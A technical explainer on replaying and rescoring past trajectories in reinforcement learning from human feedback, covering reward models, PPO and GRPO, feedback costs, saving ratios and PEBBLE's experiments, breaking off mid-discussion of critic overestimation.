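# Replaying and prioritising past trajectories to reduce feedback queries in reinforcement learning from human feedback

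## How feedback enters training, and what a replay buffer does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that a program uses to compute a reward after each action, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. For many tasks, such as a robot's backflip or a considerate answer from a chatbot, nobody knows how to write a good formula, though most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF, which ChatGPT later made famous, to 2011 work on learning from preferences, in which people compare behaviours instead of grading them.

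In experience replay, which is a separate idea from reinforcement learning, the trainer keeps records of past behaviour in a replay buffer and trains on them again. This is attractive for RLHF because it costs money to produce each piece of behaviour and have it judged. The costs come from human labels, calls to the model that scores behaviour, newly generated samples, and gradient steps (single adjustments of a network's weights). These four costs can change independently, so it matters where in the training loop each one arises.

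### From comparisons to a score

The policy is the system being trained, a rule (nearly always a neural network) that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. A trajectory is the record of one complete attempt, such as a simulated robot's episode of movement, the denoising steps an image generator takes to produce a picture, or a language model's written answer.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that later work has mostly kept. Three processes run side by side:

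1. The policy acts and produces trajectories, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted score.
2. Software cuts short segments out of those trajectories and sends them in pairs to a teacher, who picks the better one. Each such request is a query.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the teacher's choices. Its predictions are the scores in the first process.

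The teacher may be a person or a script that stands in for one, and Christiano and colleagues used both. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose one or called a tie, taking three to five seconds per query on average. The script chose the clip with the higher true reward, which was hidden from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 queries brought the policy close to the performance it reached when trained directly on the true reward, although the results with a human teacher come from a single run per task.

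Human feedback in these experiments covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, labelled episodes train the reward model, while unlabelled ones still train the policy. RLHF therefore already greatly reduces the number of human labels needed, and any reduction from replay is additional.

To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model uses a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat r$ for the number the reward model gives to each step, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of those numbers over two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

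$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the teacher's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher prefers the first segment and 1.31 if the teacher prefers the second, so the second case produces a larger correction to the network. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten. This would lower the 0.73 to 0.71, and it limits the effect of a single mistaken answer.

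The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Segments with sums of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before using them. The arithmetic is the same for language models, except that the reward model usually gives one number to a whole answer.

Feedback has to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

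### From scores to a better policy

Most RLHF uses policy-gradient methods for the first process. They shift the network's weights so that outputs with good scores become more probable and outputs with bad scores less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction to move in:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

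Here $\pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to action $a_n$ in situation $s_n$. For a language model, the action is the next token, a fragment of a word, and the situation is the text so far. The gradient of the probability's logarithm points towards weights that make the action more likely. $\hat A_n$ is the advantage, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages over the $N$ actions in a batch.

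The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Raw scores would give the same update direction on average, but with far more noise. If every answer in a batch scores between 7 and 8, raw scores push all of them up strongly, and only the small differences between those pushes distinguish better answers from worse ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

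Two algorithms dominate the language-model literature, and they differ mainly in where this baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, trains an extra network to predict how well things will go from each point. For a language model that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), dispenses with it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them all, and compares each with the rest:

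$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In mathematics and coding, a checking program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one often replaces the reward model. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If one answer in a group of four is right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single right answer would have an advantage of about +7.9. If all the answers in a group score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, though generating and scoring it takes as much computation as any other group.

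A group-relative advantage therefore depends on the other answers in the group as well as on the answer itself. The same right answer would have a much smaller advantage if it were sampled a thousand steps later, among mostly right answers.

### Why common methods discard trajectories

The policy-gradient formula averages over what the current policy would do. One gradient step changes the weights, so the batch then comes, strictly speaking, from a different policy. Training is called on-policy when the data comes from the current policy and off-policy when it comes from another or earlier one. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same trajectories with the plain formula often led to destructively large updates.

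A standard correction is the importance ratio, an output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If an action had probability 0.10 when the old policy took it and has 0.13 now, $\rho$ is 1.3, and the trainer counts the action as if it had turned up 1.3 times as often. This repairs the average in principle, although with old data the ratios can vary so wildly that the repair is useless in practice. PPO deals with modest drift by limiting how much the ratio can do. It maximises

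$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the band by the nearest edge. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the action above. With a positive advantage, its ratio of 1.3 counts only as 1.2, the objective is flat there, and the action gets no further push upwards. With a negative advantage the minimum picks the unclipped term, so training still pushes the action down, as it should, because the policy has moved the wrong way. GRPO borrows this objective, applies it token by token, and adds a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model.

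Schulman and colleagues tested what happens without the limit. They trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps each and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the same objective averaged −0.39, which is worse than random, though the average was negative only because of a very low score on one task.

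PPO thus allows several passes over each fresh batch before discarding it, which is a limited form of reuse. The replay ratio is the number of trajectories used in training divided by the number of new trajectories generated. Here it equals the number of passes, and it stays low. Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps per batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one, in which case $\rho$ is exactly 1 and the clipping never acts.

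*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes current practice with language models as overwhelmingly on-policy because fresh data avoids the mismatch between policies and takes relatively few resources to generate. A language model needs only forward passes, whereas a robot has to move physically. This resource advantage has weakened because reasoning models may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and Lambert describes generation as by far the tighter bottleneck in training them. *TrajEvolve* (2026) instead assumes that every sampled answer takes substantial resources to generate, and treats reusing old answers as the language-model counterpart of experience replay. Which assumption holds depends largely on answer length.

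The mismatch between old data and the current model is harder to dismiss. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a simple method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One version drew all its answers from the starting model, and the other drew them from the current model. They performed about equally early on, while the models were still similar, but the version with current answers did clearly better later. This result marks an extreme, because sampling everything from the starting model makes the data about as stale as it can be. A buffer that holds answers from only the last few dozen updates has much fresher data.

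In practice, training is often not strictly on-policy. Many systems generate answers on one set of machines and update weights on another, without either waiting for the other, so the policy learns from answers produced by a slightly older version of itself. Lambert considers nearly on-policy data good enough for stable learning. Replay reuses older answers, so it depends on how far off-policy the data can be before learning becomes unstable.

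### The replay buffer

A buffer entry for RLHF holds the prompt or starting situation, the output (every action or token), its score, and the probability the policy gave to the output when producing it. The trainer needs that probability to compute the importance ratio later. It must be handled with care because, as Lambert notes, generation software and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

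The simplest buffer has a fixed capacity and works first in, first out. New trajectories enter, and once the buffer is full the oldest leave. To build a training batch, the trainer draws entries uniformly, each with the same chance. (Prioritised sampling changes only this step, by giving some entries better odds.)

A trainer might keep a buffer of 10,000 trajectories. Before each update, the policy generates 500 new ones, and the trainer then draws 1,500 from the buffer, with repeats allowed, so the replay ratio is 3. Each trajectory stays for 20 updates and is drawn three times on average, though about one in twenty is never drawn. Doubling the buffer's capacity leaves that average at three, because it depends only on how many trajectories are drawn and generated per update, but each trajectory now stays for 40 updates and the typical entry is twice as old. How often data is reused and how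 stale it is are therefore separate settings, and readers can infer little about one from the other.

Replay methods differ in how they store answers and when they reuse them. *Buffer Matters* (2026) lists one method with a first-in-first-out buffer of recent answers, another that mixes stored answers with fresh ones, and a third that uses the buffer only when every answer in the current batch has scored zero, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) remove an answer once it reaches a maximum age in training steps and keep all the fresh answers in every batch, on the grounds that language-model policies drift quickly with each gradient step.

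Replay fits some algorithms more easily than others. Deep Q-networks, whose success at Atari games made replay buffers familiar, estimate the value of each action and can learn from a recorded step whichever policy took it. Policy gradient methods cannot reuse steps from other policies so freely. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradients partly because the reward model keeps changing during training and they wanted a method robust to that. Scores stored in a buffer can become outdated for the same reason, since each comes from the reward model as it was when the score was stored.

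### Stored labels and stored trajectories

RLHF systems often keep a second store, for preference labels, which is easy to confuse with the replay buffer. Christiano and colleagues recorded every usable comparison as a triple of two segments and the teacher's choice. For Atari games they kept only the latest 3,000 of these labels and looped over them continuously, so that new labels would carry enough weight. This first-in-first-out buffer is used to train the reward model and does not train the policy directly.

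The reward model reused its labels heavily from the beginning. It typically processed one label for every ten steps of play, or five million over a run of 50 million steps. With 5,500 labels from a human teacher, each label was therefore used about 900 times on average. The policy's own experience was not reused in this way. With language models, Lambert reports that reward models usually see their preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. *DeepSeekMath*, however, describes a "replay mechanism" that mixes 10% of historical data into the retraining of its reward model, while the policy still learned from fresh answers.

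The two stores also become outdated in different ways. A preference label records a teacher's judgement of two clips. Later policy updates don't make that judgement false, though the clips may show behaviour the policy no longer produces. A stored trajectory's score can become outdated as the reward model changes, and its stored probability becomes outdated as the policy changes, so training on the trajectory has to account for both.

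## Which feedback costs replay can and cannot reduce

Replay affects human labels, reward-model calls, generated samples and gradient steps differently. For instance, a gradient step takes the same computation whether the batch holds new or old trajectories.

In the earlier example, the trainer has a buffer of 10,000 trajectories, generates 500 before each update and trains on 1,500. Compared with generating all 1,500 afresh, replay cuts the number of generated trajectories by two thirds, and the number of scores by the same fraction if every new trajectory needs one. The gradient computation stays the same. Compared with generating 500 and training on only those, replay doesn't reduce the number of trajectories generated or scored per update and triples the gradient computation, so it is worthwhile only if the policy reaches its target in fewer updates.

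Human labels do not appear in this arithmetic at all. Whether replay saves any depends on how the labels are tied to the trajectories.

### The argument in four premises

The case for replay as a way of saving feedback rests on four premises:

1. Each new trajectory costs a judgement.
2. An old judgement stays valid.
3. An old trajectory still teaches the current policy.
4. Reusing it does no harm that outweighs the saving.

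If all four premises hold, a trainer can replace some new trajectories with old ones and reach the same result with fewer judgements. Each premise has been questioned. Buyya (2026) argues in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that trajectories must be generated repeatedly because the policy changes with every update, which amounts to rejecting the third premise. Only experiments can settle how much a policy can still learn from an old trajectory. The premise that each new trajectory requires a judgement is easier to check, because it depends on who or what does the judging, which a developer knows before training starts.

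Replay usually doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because a reward model already lets the policy practise without a person watching. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that explicitly separates labelling from policy training. In each of $N$ phases, people compare $M$ pairs of trajectories, the algorithm estimates a reward function from their choices, and the policy then goes through $T$ updates against that fixed estimate, with $n$ fresh samples for each update. In total, people answer $NM$ queries and the policy updates use $NTn$ samples. Replay could reduce $n$ without changing $M$. The proofs assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward function has a simple known form, so they help to explain why a few labels can be enough, but they don't predict how many a chatbot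 needs.

### Five arrangements

| What judges the output | What each new trajectory costs in judgements | What replay can lower |
|---|---|---|
| A person who scores every output | One human label | Human labels and generated samples |
| A reward model, frozen before policy training | One cheap model call | Generated samples and model calls, but no human labels |
| A reward model, refitted during training | One cheap model call; human labels arrive on a schedule | Generated samples; human labels only if training ends sooner |
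| A paid or slow model | One or more expensive calls | Judge calls and generated samples |
| An automatic checker | One run of a program | Mostly generated samples |

Replay can save the most where a person scores every output, because each trajectory the policy does not generate is one fewer label to buy. Published prices for a human comparison differ by more than a factor of ten. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with annotators spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55, but bases this on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, not on current market prices. Lambert puts the 2026 price at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

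At such prices, scoring every output by hand soon becomes impractical. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a training run that used a paid judge model and batches of 256 trajectories. If people had scored the trajectories at $1.30 each, a thousand batches would have cost about $333,000. At the rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week achieved for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 256,000 labels would take 85 to 128 weeks. Using every trajectory three times would reduce the cost to about $111,000, provided that old trajectories were as useful for training as new ones.

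A developer can also replace the person with a model, which lowers the price much further. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent for a synthetic comparison of helpful answers, including generating the conversation and collecting 32 votes from a judge model. That is roughly 130 times cheaper than their human comparisons, whereas replay can at best divide the labelling cost by the replay ratio. The two kinds of label are not interchangeable, though. Human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of their three models, but only when they spent $13,000 on it, and it never did so on summarisation.

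Language models are normally trained with a frozen reward model. The developer collects human preferences, trains the reward model on them and only then starts to optimise the policy. Replay cannot reduce the number of labels in this setup, because they are all collected before the policy generates its first training answer. It does save calls to the reward model, but the benefit may be small. A conventional reward model reads a finished answer in one forward pass, while the policy has to write it token by token, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the scoring time as negligible.

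Replay can still reduce generation, and the savings add up over a whole project. According to Lambert, developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. The trial runs can all use the same set of labels, but each has to generate its own answers.

Replay's effect on the number of feedback queries is less clear when the developer refits the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with simulated robots, but its teacher is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The algorithm has separate settings for how long the policy acts in each iteration, how many gradient steps it takes on batches from the replay buffer, how often the teacher gets queries, and how many it gets each time. If the teacher answers $M$ queries every $K$ iterations and training lasts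 $L$ iterations, the total is $ML/K$, and no replay setting appears in that formula.

Replay can still lower the total by making $L$ smaller. In a hypothetical example, a teacher who answers 40 queries every 50 iterations answers 800 in a run of 1,000 iterations. If replay brings the policy to the same level after 600 iterations, the teacher answers 480. This saving isn't guaranteed, because a shorter run also gives the reward model fewer labels to learn from. Wang and colleagues also rescore the whole buffer after each refit, which adds reward-model calls.

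When feedback comes from human teachers, the contract may also limit how much money replay saves. Lambert describes a smaller preference-data contract that costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. If the policy learns faster than planned in week four, the developer may still have to pay for weeks five and six.

In current language-model training, the case for using replay to save feedback is strongest with paid and slow judges. Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, point out that scoring then becomes a full language-model workload. In their experiments, the policy could write up to 15,000 tokens per answer and the judge up to 20,000. The smallest policy had 1.5 billion parameters, while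 its judge had 9 billion. Judging an answer can therefore take more computation than writing it.

The number of judge calls depends on the scoring scheme. For a group of eight answers in *MatrixReward* (2026), scoring each answer separately takes eight calls, comparing every pair takes 28, and judging each pair on one criterion at a time takes 112. Over a whole run, the judge processed 0.07 billion tokens under the schemes that used the fewest and 2 billion under the one that used the most, which also produced the best-performing policy. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), where a judge marks answers against lists of criteria, ordinary GRPO made about 7,700 judge requests per policy step on medical questions and 6,900 on science questions.

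Here each new trajectory needs at least one judgement, and often several. In pairwise judging, an answer's score comes from comparisons with the others in its group, so a trainer who replays the whole group can keep the old judgements. But a new group of seven fresh answers and one old one needs all 28 comparisons, because the judge has not seen any of those pairs.

The value of saving a judge call depends on whether the developer is short of money or time. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two otherwise matched runs, one with a large judge that writes out its verdicts and one with a small judge that does not. Total judging time was 24.98 hours with the large judge and 2.33 hours with the small one. The runs themselves took 11 hours 12 minutes and 8 hours 52 minutes, a much smaller difference, because many judge calls ran in parallel.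 Making fewer calls would reduce a per-call bill proportionally but would shorten the run by much less.

Elapsed time alone can also understate the computation that feedback requires. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge model lengthened training by a third, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. It also raised the number of graphics processors (GPUs) from four to five, so the total rose by about two thirds, from 35 to 58.5 GPU-hours. Sometimes the judge also limits how fast training can run. *RubricEM* halved its hardware after a week because the outside judging service could not keep up. Replaying old trajectories with stored scores would have let those machines keep training without more calls to the judge.

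When an automatic checker provides the feedback, reducing queries saves little time because checking is a small part of each training step. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training steps of a model with 14 billion parameters and answers of up to 16,000 tokens. On mathematics, generation took 72% of the time, checking 5% and training 23%. On programming, where the checker has to run the code, the shares were 66%, 13% and 21%. A judge model with 7 billion parameters took 7%, so the share spent on feedback depends on the type of judge. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a larger share for generation at the same maximum length, 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model, and more than 95% when answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more.

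These shares limit how much time replay can save. If the mathematics run used each answer three times and took the same number of gradient steps, generation and checking would fall from 77 units of time to about 26, training would stay at 23, and the total would fall from 100 to 49. If the older answers were so much less useful for training that the run needed twice as many gradient steps, the total would be 97. However often answers were reused, the total could not fall below 23 unless the policy also needed fewer gradient steps.

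The estimate of 49 is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that generating a third of the answers takes a third of the time. Gao and colleagues found that the longest answer in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one, and the other processors sit idle until it is finished. A batch with a third as many answers may still contain a very long one. Skipping generation in two out of three updates would come closer to the full saving, but the data would be staler.

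### Measuring the saving

The saving ratio expresses a reduction in queries as a single number. For a target level of performance $\tau$, it is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{Q_{\text{baseline}}(\tau)}{Q_{\text{method}}(\tau)}$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries needed to reach the target. The ratio belongs to a target as much as to a method. Imagine a robot task, with all figures invented, on which the baseline needs 1,000 queries to reach 60% success and the replay method needs 500. The saving ratio is 2. To reach 90% success, the baseline needs 6,000 queries and the method 1,500, so the ratio is 4. Both numbers describe the same two runs. The ratio rises because the baseline's progress slows down sooner: going from 60% to 90% costs it another 5,000 queries, against 1,000 for the method.

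Anyone who picks the target after seeing the results can therefore pick the one with the more favourable ratio. Ratios at high targets are also harder to measure. If the baseline's success rate barely moves between 5,000 and 7,000 queries, a small random fluctuation can put the point where it reaches 90% anywhere in that range, and the ratio anywhere from 3.3 to 4.7. Measuring the ratio therefore requires several runs with different random seeds. If the baseline stops at 5,000 queries without having reached 90%, the experiment shows only that the ratio is above 3.3.

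How much money a given saving ratio is worth also depends on who answers the queries. In the invented example, replay saves 4,500 queries at the high target, which is worth $5,850 if people answer at $1.30 per query and $45 if a judge model answers at one cent.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Replay trains the policy on old trajectories and usually also increases the number of gradient steps per new trajectory. The extra steps alone might speed up learning, as PPO's repeated passes over fresh data can.

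A third run, in which the baseline takes extra gradient steps without replay, can separate the effect of those steps from the effect of reusing old trajectories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline needs 6,000 queries with one pass over each fresh batch and 3,000 with four passes, and that four passes match the replay method's gradient steps per new trajectory. If the replay method needs 1,500 queries, its saving ratio against the one-pass baseline is 4. A factor of 2 comes from the extra steps, which need no buffer, and only the remaining factor of 2 comes from the old trajectories.

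Matching the number of steps can be unfair to the baseline, because too many passes over one small batch may harm its performance. It is safer to run the baseline both with matched steps and with its best number of passes, then compare replay with the better result. Unequal tuning can also bias the comparison. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates for a new base model, and if the replay method gets ten tries while the baseline gets one, it has an advantage unrelated to replay.

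Researchers already control for other resources in this way. *RRC* (2026), which introduces a way to turn a judge model's rankings into rewards, includes a baseline with extra reward-model computation to test whether the improvement came only from more judging. The corresponding baseline for prioritised sampling is uniform replay with the same buffer, replay ratio and number of gradient steps, so that only the choice of trajectories differs.

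## Rescoring old experience when the reward model changes

Replay can reduce feedback queries only if old judgements stay valid. A reward model's scores often become outdated because each refit on new labels changes its estimates.

Suppose a simulated robot lunges forward, and a reward model trained on 50 comparisons gives that step a reward of 0.8. In the next 50 comparisons, the teacher rejects several lunges that end in a fall, and the refitted model would give the same step 0.2. If the robot then lunges again and the old step has not been rescored, the buffer holds two nearly identical steps with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. A network trained on both will predict about 0.5, which matches neither version of the reward model.

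Two versions of the reward model can score the same step differently even when they predict the same choices between clips. For example, a refit could add 0.3 to every step's score without changing any prediction about clips of equal length, because those predictions depend only on the difference between the clips' total scores. In a buffer that mixes old and new scores, recent steps would then score 0.3 higher than equally good earlier ones.

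Small errors in the reward model's scores also add up. Replay methods for robots usually train a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward after an action, counting each later step a little less than the one before. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a score that is 0.1 too high at every step can raise the critic's prediction by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

### The cost of discarding old trajectories

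Christiano and colleagues largely avoided the conflict by training on-policy, which discarded each trajectory before its score was far out of date. The algorithm for their robot tasks limits how far the policy moves in each update, and a policy may explore too little when its reward keeps changing, so they still had to adjust the setting that encourages varied actions.

This choice means that every update needs new trajectories. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that it also increases the number of human labels needed, because a policy that learns little from each step must train for longer and so needs more supervision.

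That argument is strongest if queries arrive at a constant rate, but Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken. The teacher therefore answered roughly as many queries between 10 and 20 million steps as between 20 and 40 million. On such a schedule, doubling the length of a run adds a fixed number of queries instead of doubling the total.

The extra steps were also cheap in simulation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computation, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels needed was already bringing diminishing returns. On-policy training would be much more expensive for a physical robot, which can't practise faster than real time.

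### How PEBBLE reuses old steps

Lee and colleagues keep the old behaviour and replace its scores. PEBBLE works as follows:

1. **Exploration without a teacher.** For the first 10,000 steps, the policy earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current situation and its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a teacher can hardly tell which of two twitching robots runs better, so this phase gives the teacher more varied clips to compare.
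2. **Preference queries.** On the locomotion tasks, the teacher compares pairs of clips every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 episodes. Depending on the task and the budget, each session has 20 to 140 queries.
3. **Reward fitting.** Three small networks, which together form the reward model, train on the labels collected so far.
4. **Rescoring.** The refitted reward model scores every step in the buffer again and overwrites the old scores. This includes the steps from the exploration phase, whose original reward had nothing to do with the task.
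5. **Policy updates.** The policy and its critic train on random batches from the buffer while the robot continues to act. After another 20,000 steps, the process returns to the queries.

For the policy updates, PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Its critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. For each stored step, the critic's prediction moves towards the target

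$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the step's score, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The term with $\alpha$ rewards unpredictable actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

SAC takes $s$, $a$ and $s'$ from the buffer and the next action $a'$ from the current policy, so, like a deep Q-network, it needs no importance ratio. The recorded transitions stay valid when the reward model is refit. Only the stored scores $\hat r$ become wrong, and rescoring replaces them.

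Rescoring is meant to reduce human queries, but it requires many more reward-model calls. A budget of 1,400 queries at 140 per session allows ten sessions. If a session takes place every 20,000 steps and the buffer keeps everything, the reward model rescores 20,000 steps after the first session, 40,000 after the second, and 200,000 after the last, for a total of 1.1 million. It also scores each step once when the step enters the buffer, which adds 200,000 calls. On the Quadruped task, where the same budget was spread over 20 sessions of 70 queries, the rescoring total would be 4.2 million, nearly four times as many for twice the sessions.

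These calls take little compute because each reward network has only three layers of 256 units. The same procedure would be impractical if the reward model were a judge that wrote thousands of tokens for each verdict. The rescoring also stops once the query budget runs out, because the reward model no longer changes.

### What PEBBLE's experiments compared

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated locomotion tasks (Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped) and six tasks for a simulated robot arm. A script answered the queries using the hidden true reward, and every result is an average of ten runs. Their baseline, Preference PPO, is a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses PPO as the learning algorithm.

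| | PEBBLE | Preference PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | SAC with a rescored buffer | PPO on fresh trajectories |
| Exploration before the first query | 10,000 steps | None in the main comparison |
| Choice of queries | Pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even | Pairs on which the reward networks disagree most |
| Scripted queries, locomotion | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 1,400 or 2,100 |

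On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even though Lee and colleagues gave it 2,100 queries. If the target for each method is to match its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, Preference PPO would therefore need more than 2,100/1,400 = 1.5 times as many queries as PEBBLE, although the two targets are different levels of performance.

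The comparison doesn't show that rescored replay caused this saving, because the methods differ in several other ways. SAC generally learns from fewer steps than on-policy algorithms, whatever the source of the reward. Exploration also helps by itself, since Preference PPO performed better on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to it. They also don't report matching the number of gradient steps.

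The difference in how the two methods choose queries probably matters less. On Quadruped, both rules worked better than picking pairs at random, and on Walker and Cheetah neither gave a further gain.

A test on Quadruped gives cleaner evidence about rescoring. Using 1,400 scripted queries throughout, Lee and colleagues started from SAC with neither technique, then added rescoring, and then exploration. Rescoring improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. The algorithm and number of queries were the same with and without rescoring, so the first gain comes from updating the old scores. But the test covers only one task, and it measures improvement at a fixed number of queries, so it doesn't show what proportion of queries rescoring saves.

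The robot-arm tasks needed much more feedback. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks and outperformed Preference PPO, but it used between 2,500 and 50,000 scripted queries, depending on the task. A script answers instantly and consistently, without fatigue. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000 queries.

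Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours by giving feedback themselves, spending at most an hour on each. They used 50 queries to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged robot to backflip, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They also used 200 queries to teach the Walker to walk on both legs. With the benchmark's own reward formula, it had earned the maximum score while walking on only one.

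Christiano and colleagues taught a similar robot to do a backflip with 900 queries. The 18-fold difference from the 50 queries used here can't be treated as a saving ratio, because the learning algorithm, exploration phase and teachers were all different, and neither group measured how good its backflips were. Christiano and colleagues also finished in less than an hour, so the saving in human time may be much smaller than the saving in queries.

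### Leaving some scores frozen

Muslimani and Taylor (2024) provide a second test of outdated scores in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to use poor behaviour that nobody had judged, so they recorded 50,000 steps from a policy that acted at random and gave each step a reward of zero, the lowest the task allows. They trained the reward model on these steps before asking for any feedback, and also put them in the replay buffer. Training then followed PEBBLE or a similar method, including the rescoring.

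When Muslimani and Taylor left the scores of the random steps at zero for the whole run, the policy performed worse than with rescoring. They suggest that zero is slightly wrong for many of these steps, and that rescoring can correct the error as the reward model improves. They tested this only on the Walker task, with a script that gave numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The frozen scores were also invented rather than produced by an earlier reward model, so the experiment shows the harm of uncorrected scores more than the harm of outdated ones.

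Rescoring can only be as accurate as the reward model. When Muslimani and Taylor gave zeros to steps from a fully trained Cheetah policy, their method failed. The reward model had learned from the same false labels, so rescoring the buffer would not reliably correct them.

Adding zero-scored steps saved feedback when the data really was poor. On Quadruped with 500 scripted queries, PEBBLE reached an average final score of 350 over five runs, and 753 with the random steps labelled zero in advance. On Walker with 100 queries, the scores were 174 and 490. The PEBBLE baseline had access to the same random steps, so the improvement does not come simply from having more data. Its low scores also show that PEBBLE's good results with 1,400 queries do not carry over to much smaller query budgets.

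Muslimani and Taylor tested such methods on people outside the research team, which fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed had done. Their 16 participants taught simple balancing tasks with 40 or 48 queries, and the version with zero-scored steps again did better than PEBBLE alone. Both versions rescored the buffer, so the study does not measure the effect of rescoring, but it does show that ordinary users can teach a system that learns from replay.

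### Overestimated values and synthetic experience

Even with up-to-date scores, a critic can make large errors about actions that the buffer doesn't contain. Suppose the buffer records two actions in some situation, worth 4 and 5, and the critic estimates that a third, never tried there, is worth 9. Many algorithms build their targets from the action with the highest estimated value. With a score of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the preceding step is then 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. If the estimate is wrong, the error spreads to earlier steps, and further as those steps are replayed.

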